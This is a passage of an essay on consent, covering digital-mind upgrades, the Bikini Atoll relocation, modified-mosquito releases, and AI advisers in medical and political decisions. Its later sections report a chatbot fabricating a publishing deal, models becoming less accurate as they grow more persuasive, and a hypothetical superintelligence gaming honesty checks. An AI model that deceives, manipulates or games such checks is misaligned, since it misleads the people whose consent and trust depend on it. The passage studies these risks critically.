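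He also accepts that later generations might care no more about us than we care about *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species. He presents this as a loss that comes with progress, and adds that people could end the project if it made humanity worse off. But they would first have to recognise the harm, and stopping would not undo earlier changes.

### A saved copy with a veto

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) worry that a person might alter her motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, then refuse to reverse the change because her new motives make her want to keep it. One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved state of a digital mind observe the effects of a later modification, then approve or veto it. They do not work out an example.

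Lena is a digital mind who translates novels and is close to her brother. She is considering an upgrade that would make her far better at mathematics than any human. Before the upgrade, she makes an exact copy of herself and leaves it switched off. She also writes down what she wants the copy to check, such as whether she still translates and still sees her brother.

A year later, the upgraded Lena has proved several important theorems and says she has never been happier. She has given up translating and finds her brother's conversation painfully slow. She wants to keep the upgrade.

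Technicians now start the saved copy, for whom no time has passed. She studies the records and talks to her brother and the upgraded Lena. The theorems impress her, but she is appalled that the upgraded Lena has lost interest in her brother, so she vetoes the upgrade.

The saved copy can see the results and still has the values Lena had when she agreed to the trial. No human patient is in that position, because by the time she knows the results, the enhancement may have changed her. The upgraded Lena's approval is weak evidence, for the reason Agar gives, but that reason does not apply to the saved copy.

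The copy still does not know what it is like to be the upgraded Lena. She can learn that the upgraded Lena is happy, but perhaps not why the mathematics is worth so much to her. If the technicians gave the copy the same experience, she might stop being an independent judge. The upgraded Lena may also be so much cleverer that she could talk the copy into anything, so it would be safer for someone else to choose the evidence and limit contact between the two.

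The veto may also be too conservative. A six-year-old who inspected her adult self might be horrified that she no longer played with dolls. In Pettigrew's terms for weighing different selves, the procedure gives all the weight to the earlier self. Lena could soften this by telling the copy to allow for changes of taste and veto only particular losses, or by having the copy wait several years before judging.

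Using the veto would also harm the upgraded Lena, who has lived for a year, has plans and does not want to be deleted. Lena's original consent might not justify deleting her, particularly if she is now different enough to count as another person. The technicians could let both versions live, but the veto would then create a second Lena without undoing the upgrade, and the two might have to share their savings.

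If Lena upgrades herself repeatedly, it also matters which copy judges the upgrades. If the copy from just before each upgrade judges only that upgrade, her values could drift as far as the society's did in the numerical example, with every copy approving. The first copy would notice the drift, but if it could veto everything, Lena would remain tied to the values she had on the day it was made. A reasonable compromise might be to let the most recent copy decide on small changes and to consult the first one whenever the total change became large.

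### What humans could use instead

A biological human cannot leave a copy of herself in storage. If an enhancement wore off completely, she could try it, return to normal and then decide. She would have one advantage over Lena's copy, because she would remember something of the experience. But the experience might already have changed her values, and an ordinary brain might remember very little of thoughts it could not have produced.

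For a permanent enhancement, she could write down beforehand what would count as failure. Lyreskog and McKeown mention an argument that such documents should not carry much weight in dementia care, because a healthy person has no access to the self she will become. The same objection would apply here if the document settled the outcome, but it would be less serious if the document only triggered a review by unenhanced friends who had known her before. They could see the results and might remember what she used to care about, although they might also miss her company and want her back for their own sake.

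A society could do something similar by leaving part of its population out of each step and giving that group the power to halt the next one. The group would keep the old values for a while, but it would have interests of its own, and living alongside enhanced people would gradually change its values too. It might also fall so far behind that it could no longer understand what it was judging. Brennan expects people who refuse all enhancement to have the same trouble understanding science.

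For the allocation decision, the closest equivalent to Lena's copy might be a trial in one region, with people elsewhere deciding whether to extend it. Those people would have a real example to study, and their values would not yet have changed much. But the digital minds created for the trial would be in the same position as the upgraded Lena, because a veto could end their lives.

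## Bikini Atoll and modified mosquitoes: consent by a whole community

If Lena keeps her upgrade, other digital minds can still decline theirs, but a division of resources would bind everyone. Communities have occasionally had to make such decisions for all their members at once. In 1946 the US Navy asked the people of Bikini Atoll to give up their home for nuclear tests, and in the 2010s malaria researchers asked villagers in Burkina Faso to accept genetically modified mosquitoes. Few of the islanders or villagers had any experience of the technology, and both projects were meant mainly to benefit others.

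### What the Navy asked

In January 1946 the Navy chose Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, for Operation Crossroads, a series of atomic tests against warships. It wanted a site under American control, far from shipping and air routes, with a sheltered anchorage and few people to move. Bikini had 167 inhabitants. Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshalls, first got the agreement of the islanders' paramount chief. On 10 February he flew to Bikini with the chief and spoke to the islanders after their Sunday morning church service.

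In *The Bikinians*, the anthropologist Kiste draws on Wyatt's own account of the speech. Wyatt compared the islanders to the children of Israel, whom God had saved from their enemy and led to the Promised Land. He described the bomb and the destruction it had caused. He said that scientists were experimenting with it for the good of mankind and to end all world wars, and that the Navy had searched the whole world and found Bikini to be the best place. He asked whether they would sacrifice their island for the welfare of all men. After the islanders discussed it, their chief, Juda, answered that if the United States and the world's scientists wanted the atoll for work that would benefit all mankind, "my people will be pleased to go elsewhere".

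Both sides of this exchange come from American records. A film also exists, but it is less reliable than it looks because Wyatt and the islanders re-enacted their negotiation for the cameras just before the islanders left. CriticalPast's *Commodore Ben Wyatt asks Bikini Atoll natives to voluntary relocate* is dated 6 March, so it probably shows the re-enactment. In it, Wyatt tells his interpreter that the government wants to "turn this great destructive force into something good for mankind".

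### What the islanders understood

Kiste doubts that the islanders believed they had any choice. Outsiders had always held authority over them, first the paramount chief and then a succession of colonial governments. The United States had just defeated Japan, and Wyatt had described the weapon that ended the war. Weisgall, a lawyer who represented the islanders, adds that the Americans had been bringing food and free medical care by ship and had built a school, a store and a dispensary. The islanders were also devout Protestants, so the comparison with the children of Israel probably moved them. Weisgall concludes that they could not realistically have refused the Navy.

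The Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy's historical office, describes the same event as a vote by 165 islanders to leave temporarily. The two accounts could both be true, since people may well vote for the only option they think they have.

It is less clear what Wyatt told them about coming back. The *Memorandum of Decision and Order* of the Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which the two governments later set up to hear claims, records as an uncontested fact that American officials said the islanders could return after Operation Crossroads, which was due to end in early 1947. Weisgall found no date in the Navy's records, only a promise to return the atoll when the Navy no longer needed it. Unlike the first promise, this one let the Navy decide when the islanders could return. The islanders told a photographer that they would come back someday.

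The islanders chose their new home quickly, perhaps because they expected a short absence. Nine of the eleven family heads named Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll they already knew. Its lagoon was less than a quarter the size of Bikini's, and Navy surveys had suggested that the atoll might not support them. The paramount chief objected strongly and proposed two other atolls, but officials ruled both out.

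### What followed

A Navy press release called the move an unqualified success and said the islanders were "delighted". The food the Americans left lasted several weeks. The islanders then found that Rongerik's coconuts were small and scarce, and that some fish they had eaten safely at Bikini were poisonous there. According to the Tribunal, they starved. Time's *Atomic Age Look Homeward Angel* reported that Juda pleaded with Wyatt to let them go home. But the water around Bikini was still dangerously radioactive. In 1948 the islanders moved to Kili, an island without a usable lagoon, where food often ran short.

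The United States exploded 23 atomic and hydrogen bombs at Bikini between 1946 and 1958. The largest, in 1954, was about 750 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The tests vaporised all or part of several islands in the atoll. Some islanders went back in the early 1970s after a limited clean-up, but in 1978 doctors found that they were taking in large amounts of radioactive caesium, and the US government removed them again.

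In 2001 the Tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563.3 million, after deducting earlier American payments, for the loss of their land, the cost of restoring it and the hardship they had suffered. But the Tribunal lacked the money to pay, and the islanders received about $2.3 million, or 0.4%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court: No review of award for US nuclear weapons tests*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 2010. A study for Congress, *Loss-of-Use Damages from U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, argued that a related claim for lost use of Bikini and another atoll was significantly overstated. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the award, most of it would still be unpaid.

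On 1 October 2026 the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council that no claimant had received full compensation from the Tribunal, as Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports. The office asked the United States to release its secret records of the tests. The Marshall Islands delegation said that the people of Bikini were still displaced, and asked how there could be justice when those responsible say the matter is settled.

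### How researchers asked a village about mosquitoes

Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, hopes to reduce malaria by using a gene drive to cut the number of mosquitoes that carry it. A gene normally has an even chance of passing to each offspring, but a gene drive is passed on more often, so it can spread through a wild population. The project planned to begin with simpler modifications that would die out. On 1 July 2019 it released about 6,400 genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes in Bana, a village of some 130 family compounds in western Burkina Faso. The release was meant to show how long the mosquitoes lived and how far they flew, and it could not protect anyone in Bana from malaria.

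Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for the project, describe in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* how it asked the village for consent. The project team first studied who made decisions there, through 35 interviews and 15 group discussions. They then drew up a list of possible representatives, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and presented it to an open meeting. The villagers valued a person's spoken word, but the researchers needed a written record, and they settled on a signed form only after long discussions. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed for the village.

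Four months before the release, the project surveyed every household, usually by interviewing its head. Of those who answered, 96% agreed to the research, but only 76 of 126 could describe the release and explain that the males would have no offspring. (Pare Toe and colleagues give this as 56%, but 76 of 126 is 60%.) The rest knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. Many villagers must therefore have agreed to something they could not describe, much like the trial participants who did not understand randomisation. The survey is also weak evidence that people felt free to object, because the institute that wanted to release the mosquitoes asked the questions.

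### Genetics in Dioula

Language was part of the difficulty. Most people in Bana use Dioula to speak to neighbours whose first language is different, and Dioula had no words for much of the science. The project's first phrase for a sterile mosquito suggested castration, which villagers knew from keeping livestock. Some imagined researchers castrating mosquitoes and did not realise that the males would still mate.

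*Co‐developing a common glossary with stakeholders for engagement on new genetic approaches* (Chemonges Wanyama, Dicko and colleagues, 2021) describes how linguists and villagers found better wording. Their new phrase for the sterile males meant that the males' bodies had been changed so that females would lay eggs that did not hatch. They defined a gene as something small inside the body that creates changes in it. The villagers preferred a borrowed word for "chromosome", *koromozomu*, with an explanation attached. To explain inheritance, the team talked about albinism, which villagers already knew could run in families.

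The work cost only about $2,000, but the old phrase stayed in use, and the team had to keep explaining why it was wrong. A first explanation can evidently be hard to withdraw, which is a reason to test the wording before asking anyone to agree.

### Why the project did not ask each villager

The project asked individuals before collecting mosquitoes inside their houses, but relied on the village's agreement for the release itself. According to *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*, research ethics requires individual consent when researchers interact directly with a person, do something to her, or use private data that identify her, and releasing mosquitoes outdoors involves none of these. World Health Organization guidance likewise calls for community-level agreement to the release, and for individual consent only when researchers collect something like a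 blood sample.

This shows that the villagers were not research subjects in the usual sense, but not that the release left them unaffected, since the mosquitoes flew around their homes whether they liked it or not. The practical argument for asking the community is stronger. If every resident had to agree, one person could stop research, swamp drainage or insecticide spraying that all her neighbours wanted. Pare Toe and colleagues also report that no villager raised individual freedom to opt out of the release, and that in Bana the group's decision took precedence over individual ones.

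That is a good reason to respect the village's own way of deciding, but a weaker reason to assume everyone was content with it. A custom of deferring to leaders can make it hard to find out who disagrees.

### The critics

At the UN biodiversity conference in 2018, governments rejected a moratorium that campaigners had proposed on releasing gene-drive organisms. The planned release in Bana helped prompt the proposal, although the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Moloo (2018) argued that it was far from clear that the villages had given free, prior and informed consent. ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, questioned whether the village's representatives had the authority to decide and had received enough information.

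Other critics said that the signatories did not understand what they were signing. One representative of Bana complained that the researchers "didn't tell us about the risks, only the advantages". *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* reports these charges but casts doubt on them, because the project's surveys showed that villagers had learned a lot about mosquitoes between 2014 and 2019. The share who thought that male mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 78% to 10%. But people can know a lot about mosquitoes without having heard about the risks of a release.

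Critics also objected to payments. Researchers found that money was one of five main motives among villagers who took part in the project. Paying people to collect mosquitoes is reasonable, but it gave some households a financial interest in the project that their neighbours did not share.

Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledge that their internal audit could not guarantee that the village's decision met ethical standards. They leave that judgment to the research ethics committee, and note that neither the committee nor the regulator published its findings before the release. Outsiders therefore had little evidence beyond the project's own account.

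### The government's decision

In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved the release of a second kind of mosquito, which was fertile but produced almost only male offspring. It also had no gene drive. The national health ethics committee approved the release too, and the villages involved agreed, according to Target Malaria. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*.

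The government suspended the project a week later and ended it on 22 August. Officials sealed the laboratories and ordered all samples destroyed. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, adds that the released males were killed with insecticide and that the halt disrupted related plans in Uganda.

The reasons remain disputed. According to Patinvoh's *Burkina* (2025), the official announcement gave none. Kupferschmidt's article mentions a lack of public support. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames a disinformation campaign coordinated from Russia, along with anti-Western feeling and local activists. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) places the decision alongside other moves by the country's military rulers against foreign-backed organisations. These explanations could all be partly right.

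The halt shows that a village can settle only part of the question, not that the villages' consent was invalid. People elsewhere in the country also had views, and the government could act on those views, or claim to. A working gene drive is meant to spread, so it would affect far more people outside the villages that consented. No village, and perhaps no single country, could speak for all of them.

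### Free, prior and informed consent

Moloo invoked free, prior and informed consent, the standard in international norms for projects that affect an indigenous people's land or way of life. Those seeking consent must ask the people concerned before the decision is made and give them the relevant information, and nobody may coerce or manipulate them. The best-known statement of the standard is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it does not by itself legally bind governments.

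The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples words its consent requirement differently for different kinds of action. Article 10 forbids forcible removal and adds, "No relocation shall take place without the free, prior and informed consent" of the people concerned. They must also agree on fair compensation beforehand and, where possible, have the option of returning. For projects that affect land and resources, Article 32 requires governments to consult the people in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent. Article 19 uses the same phrase for laws and administrative measures.

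Governments and indigenous organisations disagree about whether this includes a right to refuse. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it said it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement. Many indigenous organisations reply that a government is not seeking consent if it will go ahead whatever the answer. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples' rights, read Article 19 as making consent the aim of consultation, without giving indigenous peoples a general power to block decisions. But he also held that the more a project would affect a people's life or land, the stronger the presumption that it should not proceed without their consent.

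Anaya's reading fits the text best, because the drafters flatly prohibited relocation without consent and used softer wording for most other projects. Under Article 10, the people of Bikini would have had a right to refuse relocation. It is less clear what Bana could have claimed, because although the Bobo founded the village, the Declaration does not define an indigenous people, and many African governments regard all their citizens as indigenous.

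The usual objection to a general right of refusal is that a small group could stop something that would help millions. That might justify a government in overriding the group, but the group still would not have consented. A government that overrides it should say openly that it is acting without permission, and defend that decision.

### Agreement or acquiescence

People acquiesce when they go along with a proposal because resistance seems useless. To an outsider, acquiescence can look exactly like agreement, as it probably did on Bikini. Neither Kiste nor the mosquito researchers were writing about AI, but the differences between their cases suggest what to check for if someone asks existing humans to accept a division of resources.

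Time is the easiest to measure. The people of Bikini left 25 days after Wyatt first spoke to them. In Bana, project staff had been talking to villagers for about seven years before the release. But a long discussion matters little if the plan is already fixed. The Navy had announced its choice of site before Wyatt asked for it, so even a year of talks might have changed nothing. The villagers of Bana changed some things, including the wording and the way they recorded their decision. People considering an allocation decision should hear about it while the terms are still open, and before anyone creates large numbers of digital minds whose needs would make one of the answers hard to give.

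Neither community had fully independent advice. Almost everything the islanders knew about the tests came from the Navy. Bana had more protection, but the ethics committee that reviewed the consent form belonged to the same institute that ran the research. The project could have given the village money to hire a scientist of its own choosing. (When the adviser is itself an AI system, independence is harder to establish.)

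Whether people can really refuse depends on what happens to them if they do. The information sheet in Bana promised villagers that refusing would not affect their later access to the results. The Bikini islanders had no such assurance from the navy, which supplied their food and medicine. Neither community refused, so nobody knows for certain what would have happened if one had. One useful sign is whether the party asking has prepared for a refusal, for instance by keeping another site available. Humanity has no other site, so a proposal would have to specify a tolerable arrangement that would apply if people rejected it. Otherwise they would be choosing between the proposal and whatever its proposers did next.

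The terms must also accurately describe what will be permanent. Wyatt may have sincerely believed that the islanders would soon be home, but "temporary" had no enforceable meaning, and the Navy could keep testing for as long as it wanted. A promise of a temporary allocation should therefore state when the allocation ends, who can extend it, and which effects would be irreversible. The sterile mosquitoes were easier to describe honestly, because they would die without leaving offspring. Consent to their release should not count as consent to a later gene drive release, which would need a different request.

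Remedies matter most when the other conditions fail. Before flying to Bikini, Wyatt asked the Navy what compensation he could offer, and learned that he could promise only a chance to submit claims. Operation Crossroads involved some 250 ships and 42,000 people, so resettling 167 islanders properly would have added little to its cost. If a project will benefit all mankind, those who want it can afford to set aside full compensation in advance. The same is true of an allocation that would make the total vastly larger. Paying later is riskier because the humans might by then be unable to enforce payment.

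Money set aside also needs protection. PINA's *Trump-era officials under fire as nuclear fund for Bikini islanders is squandered* (2023) reported that one of the islanders' own funds was squandered. Compensation to a community also may not reach the people who objected. In Bana, five of the 148 people who answered did not agree to the research. They could refuse to let the collectors into their houses, but they could not keep the mosquitoes out of their village. An allocation could give dissenters similar, partial protection by guaranteeing them enough to go on living much as they do now, even though they could not opt out of the changes around them.

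## AI advisers: consent when the advice cannot be checked

The people of Bikini depended on the Navy for almost everything they knew about the bomb tests. Patients depend on their doctors in much the same way, yet hardly anyone thinks this alone invalidates their consent. Some patients would rather not hear the details, and in *Montgomery* the UK Supreme Court accepted that a doctor need not discuss the risks of treatment with a patient who makes this clear.

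### Why patients can trust doctors

A patient who waives her right to information about an operation still makes a decision. She knows that it has risks she has not heard about, and she chooses to rely on the doctor's judgment of them. If consent is meant to protect her, how well it does so depends on how much the doctor deserves her trust.

A patient usually has good reasons to trust her surgeon. Other doctors examined him before he got his licence, and they can take it away. His hospital may publish his results. She can ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and she can sue if he is careless. He is also supposed to tell her if he stands to gain from her decision. She needs no medical knowledge to benefit from these safeguards, because people who have that knowledge check him on her behalf.

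John Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, and surgeons removed his spleen on the advice of his doctor at UCLA, David Golde. Moore later alleged that Golde already had research and financial interests in his cells and had not disclosed them. Golde and the university later made commercial agreements over a cell line grown from Moore's tissue. When the drug company Sandoz joined in June 1982, their compensation rose by $110,000, according to *Moore v Regents abridged*. Panelli (1990), in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, held for the majority of California's Supreme Court that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose these interests, but not for taking his property.

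Removing the spleen was an ordinary treatment for the disease, so Golde's advice may have been good. But Moore had a right to know that his doctor had another reason for giving it, because he might then have asked someone else.

### Letting a chatbot explain the operation

Surgeons in Britain often leave the detailed consent conversation to a junior doctor, who may know little about the operation. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent without knowing enough about the risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 73% had never been supervised while obtaining consent.

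Allen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might do better. They imagine Jane, who has three children and wants her fallopian tubes tied. She has already discussed contraception with her doctor, and for some weeks before the operation she can ask questions of an app called Consent-GPT. The doctor receives a transcript, confirms the information with her on the day, and remains responsible for making sure her consent is valid. Allen and colleagues add that the developers should share liability if errors in the software harm a patient.

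Their sample conversation suggests why the doctor's part matters. Jane writes that she is unsure about the operation but does not want to upset her partner. The app gives sensible advice, including that the decision is hers and that she could see a counsellor. But her remark may be a sign of pressure at home, and someone needs to notice it in the transcript and ask her about it in private. The app also changes its account of side effects. It first states flatly that the operation won't affect her periods. After she complains, it states that most women notice no change, and mentions a disputed syndrome that some people blame for changes. Jane might not spot the difference, though a gynaecologist would.

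*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent. In a Turkish trial, patients who could ask GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood the risks significantly better than patients who had the usual conversation with a doctor. In a Canadian trial, some men used ChatGPT before a consultation about vasectomy. Doctors rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for other patients, and their consultations were about three minutes shorter. The doctors may have known who had used the chatbot, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a test would be. A Chinese trial found that patients awaiting knee replacements were less anxious after AI-assisted consent, but this does not show that they were better informed.

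Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, are more sceptical. They think the evidence on AI-assisted surgical consent is still mainly simulations and document comparisons, and they found no document study that showed better comprehension. In a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery, AI editing shortened the sentences, but reviewers thought it made the descriptions of risk worse. Older interactive tools have done better, and in one review 11 of 13 improved comprehension. Most of the AI studies used models that are now several generations old, so a current model could probably explain an operation better than these studies suggest.

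Patients may also care who explains a procedure to them. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) gave 376 people in Britain the same written conversation about gallbladder surgery. Some read that the surgeon had conducted it, some that a junior doctor had, and some that an AI app had.

| Who conducted the conversation | Agreed that the consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process |
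|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| AI app | 87.6% | 59.5% |

The app did worse even though it gave the patient two weeks to ask questions, while the doctors gave ten minutes on the morning of surgery. Most participants evidently did not think that an AI explanation ruled out valid consent, although public opinion cannot determine whether consent is valid. In all three versions the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating, so the experiment does not show what people would think of an unsupervised AI.

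### An adviser that nobody can follow

A surgeon can correct a chatbot because he understands the operation. Nobody could correct a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, in this way. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that such a system could not explain some of its decisions both accurately and understandably. He gives the example of a lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. A full list of the facts and their weights would mean nothing to the applicant. An explanation of only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the result.

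Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a decision can be as complex as any such string, some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the full workings behind them.

The mathematics is correct, but consent has never required a complete explanation. Surgeons leave out nearly all of the physiology when they explain an operation, and even the demanding versions of the understanding requirement ask only for substantial understanding. A short explanation is enough if it includes everything that would change the person's decision. But a person advised by a superintelligent AI would have to rely on the AI to tell her whether it had left any of that out.

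Some proposals might be impossible to explain usefully to humans. Conitzer (2026) compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* A dog can show whether it wants dinner before a walk, but it has no view about countries, and would understand very little of the move even afterward. Conitzer does not claim that advanced AI will put humans in this position, and thinks hardly anyone has worked out how likely it is. If the allocation decision were like this, humans could not judge the proposal and could decide only whether to trust the adviser.

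### Goldman's tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson can make that kind of decision when two human experts disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between them: their arguments, the views of other experts, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use this evidence reliably even with human experts, because weighing it takes some expertise. Some of this evidence, but not all, would be almost worthless for judging superintelligent advisers.

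Arguments would lose the most value as evidence. Laypeople usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes, such as whether one expert answers every objection and the other cannot. This works among humans because people who know more about a subject tend to argue better about it. A superintelligence could probably beat any human in a debate while arguing either side, so its victory would be very weak evidence that it was right. Two superintelligent systems could debate each other, but the audience would have to hope that the truth was easier to defend than a falsehood.

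The agreement of other experts helps only if they might have disagreed. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Suppose two AI advisers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly (an invented figure). If they make their mistakes independently, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 81 cases out of 82, or about 99%. But if they always make the same mistakes, the answer they agree on is still only 90% likely to be right. Systems that learned from similar data, or from one another's output, might share many of their mistakes. Advisers from rival countries would be safer than copies of one system, though it would be hard to tell how much safer.

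Credentials depend on examiners who can recognise a good answer. Human examiners could ask a superintelligence questions whose answers they already knew or could check later, and reject it if it lied. They would then have to assume that it was equally honest about questions they could not check, and a system capable of strategy might work out which questions they could check. Other AI systems could set harder exams, but those systems would need to be examined first.

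An AI adviser's interests are harder to disclose than Golde's were, because Golde presumably knew what he hoped to gain. A company can disclose its own financial stake in a decision, but it may not know exactly what goals its training gave the adviser. If the adviser is a digital mind, it has an obvious interest in what digital minds receive, and so does any digital mind that gives a second opinion. Human advisers would have the opposite interest, but that matters less for human consent, because a person asked to give something up may reasonably want an adviser on her side. However, a human adviser might not understand the proposal.

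Of the evidence laypeople use to judge experts, track records would carry over best to AI advisers, and Goldman thinks they may be the best evidence even for human experts. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still check whether it happens when predicted. An AI whose surprising predictions had come true thousands of times would have earned a good deal of trust, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. Its record would be less useful for the allocation decision, which humans might make only once and whose results might take decades to appear. An adviser trying to influence that decision would also have good reason to be accurate about everything else until then.

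Liability gives human doctors a reason to be careful, though it is not one of Goldman's tests. A company could promise to pay for any harm its AI adviser caused. Someone would have to prove that the advice had been bad, and the courts would have to be able to make the company pay, since even a large award can go almost entirely unpaid, as it did for the people of Bikini.

### How persuasive AI already is

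People can find an argument convincing without being able to check it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. A model tried to persuade participants of a position, and the researchers compared their agreement with it, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of people who had not had the conversation. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Extra training for persuasion mattered more, raising the effect by as much as 51%.

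How persuasive the models were also depended on their instructions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, while models told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 80% to 60% when it was told to focus on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found more generally that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

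A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain points out that this does not show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. A model that has to produce many factual claims may run out of true ones. The result is still a problem for consent, because a long list of claims looks much like proper disclosure. Someone who had heard thirty relevant claims might feel well informed even if twelve of them were wrong.

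The effects also appear with real candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes of talking to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate, and used few sophisticated psychological techniques.

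Much of AI's persuasive effect wears off. In two studies from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, while skilled human persuaders moved them by 7.3. Five to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring when the conversation ends in consent, because a signed agreement can remain binding long after the persuasion has worn off.

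An AI might be able to get people to sign a consent form without convincing them of the statements in it. In the first study of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on signing were unrelated to the effects on people's opinions. Learning something new was strongly associated with a change of opinion, but not with signing.

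*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment on universal basic income, a policy that digital minds would put under particular strain. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, while a single open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times as much. But advice on the allocation decision would normally take the form of an open conversation, so the weakness of covert persuasion offers little protection for the decision that most needs it.

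Experiments with volunteers may overstate what AI can do in ordinary life, where people can walk away and hear from the other side. But none of these experiments tested a superintelligence.

Education might provide some defence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned how language models work by playing the part of one during its training, and AI then persuaded them less often. A warning alone may do less. In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues cite experiments in which robots got people to pour orange juice over a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. They argue that such robots trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist even when they know what is happening. Telling people about an influence they cannot resist does not make their consent much freer. The effect seems stronger when the robot is physically present, so it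 may be weaker with an adviser on a screen.

### Opting, converting and drifting

People can also lose control of a decision without anyone arguing them into it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) described big decisions as ones that transform people's lives, are hard to reverse, and leave them aware of the life they gave up. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. People who opt recognise that they face a big decision and make it their own. People who convert are overtaken by a new outlook and feel that they have no real alternative. People who drift arrive by small steps or inertia, without noticing that they have committed themselves.

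A woman who emigrates after long thought has opted. If she instead takes a one-year job abroad, renews it four times, and then finds that her children no longer speak her language well, she has drifted. She may still be happy with the result, because the distinction concerns only how a person enters a new life.

Ji argues that AI can make conversion or drift look like opting. A security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry in his spare time spent months talking to a chatbot, which praised his poems and offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance. He went to the meeting place it gave him, but nobody came because the AI had made up the offer and the meeting. He then printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. Ji also describes a less extreme case, a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the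 degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to.

The guard was deceived, which is a familiar kind of harm. Ji is more concerned about advice that contains no lies. A system may rank several careers and give each a probability of success. The user has plenty of options and feels no pressure, but the system has already determined what counts as success and which futures look realistic. The probability may also make the future seem more settled than it is, since it leaves out what it will be like to become the person who lives it.

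Suppose an AI adviser offered voters five ways to divide resources, each with a score for expected human welfare. They might debate the five for months without noticing that none of them delayed the creation of digital minds, or that the score left out political power. They would have chosen freely from the list, but whoever drew it up would have made the more important decision. Resources could also be committed gradually without any vote. Companies might create digital minds one batch at a time, and by the time anyone proposed a division, most of the resources might already be in use.

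Ji offers arguments and examples but no measure of how often this happens. Ji accepts that parents, teachers and newspapers also shape what people think is possible, so AI advisers may differ from them only in degree. The difference could still be large if most of the world got its options from a few similar systems. More seriously, Ji gives no clear test of whether a particular person has opted, and someone who has drifted may sincerely say that she chose.

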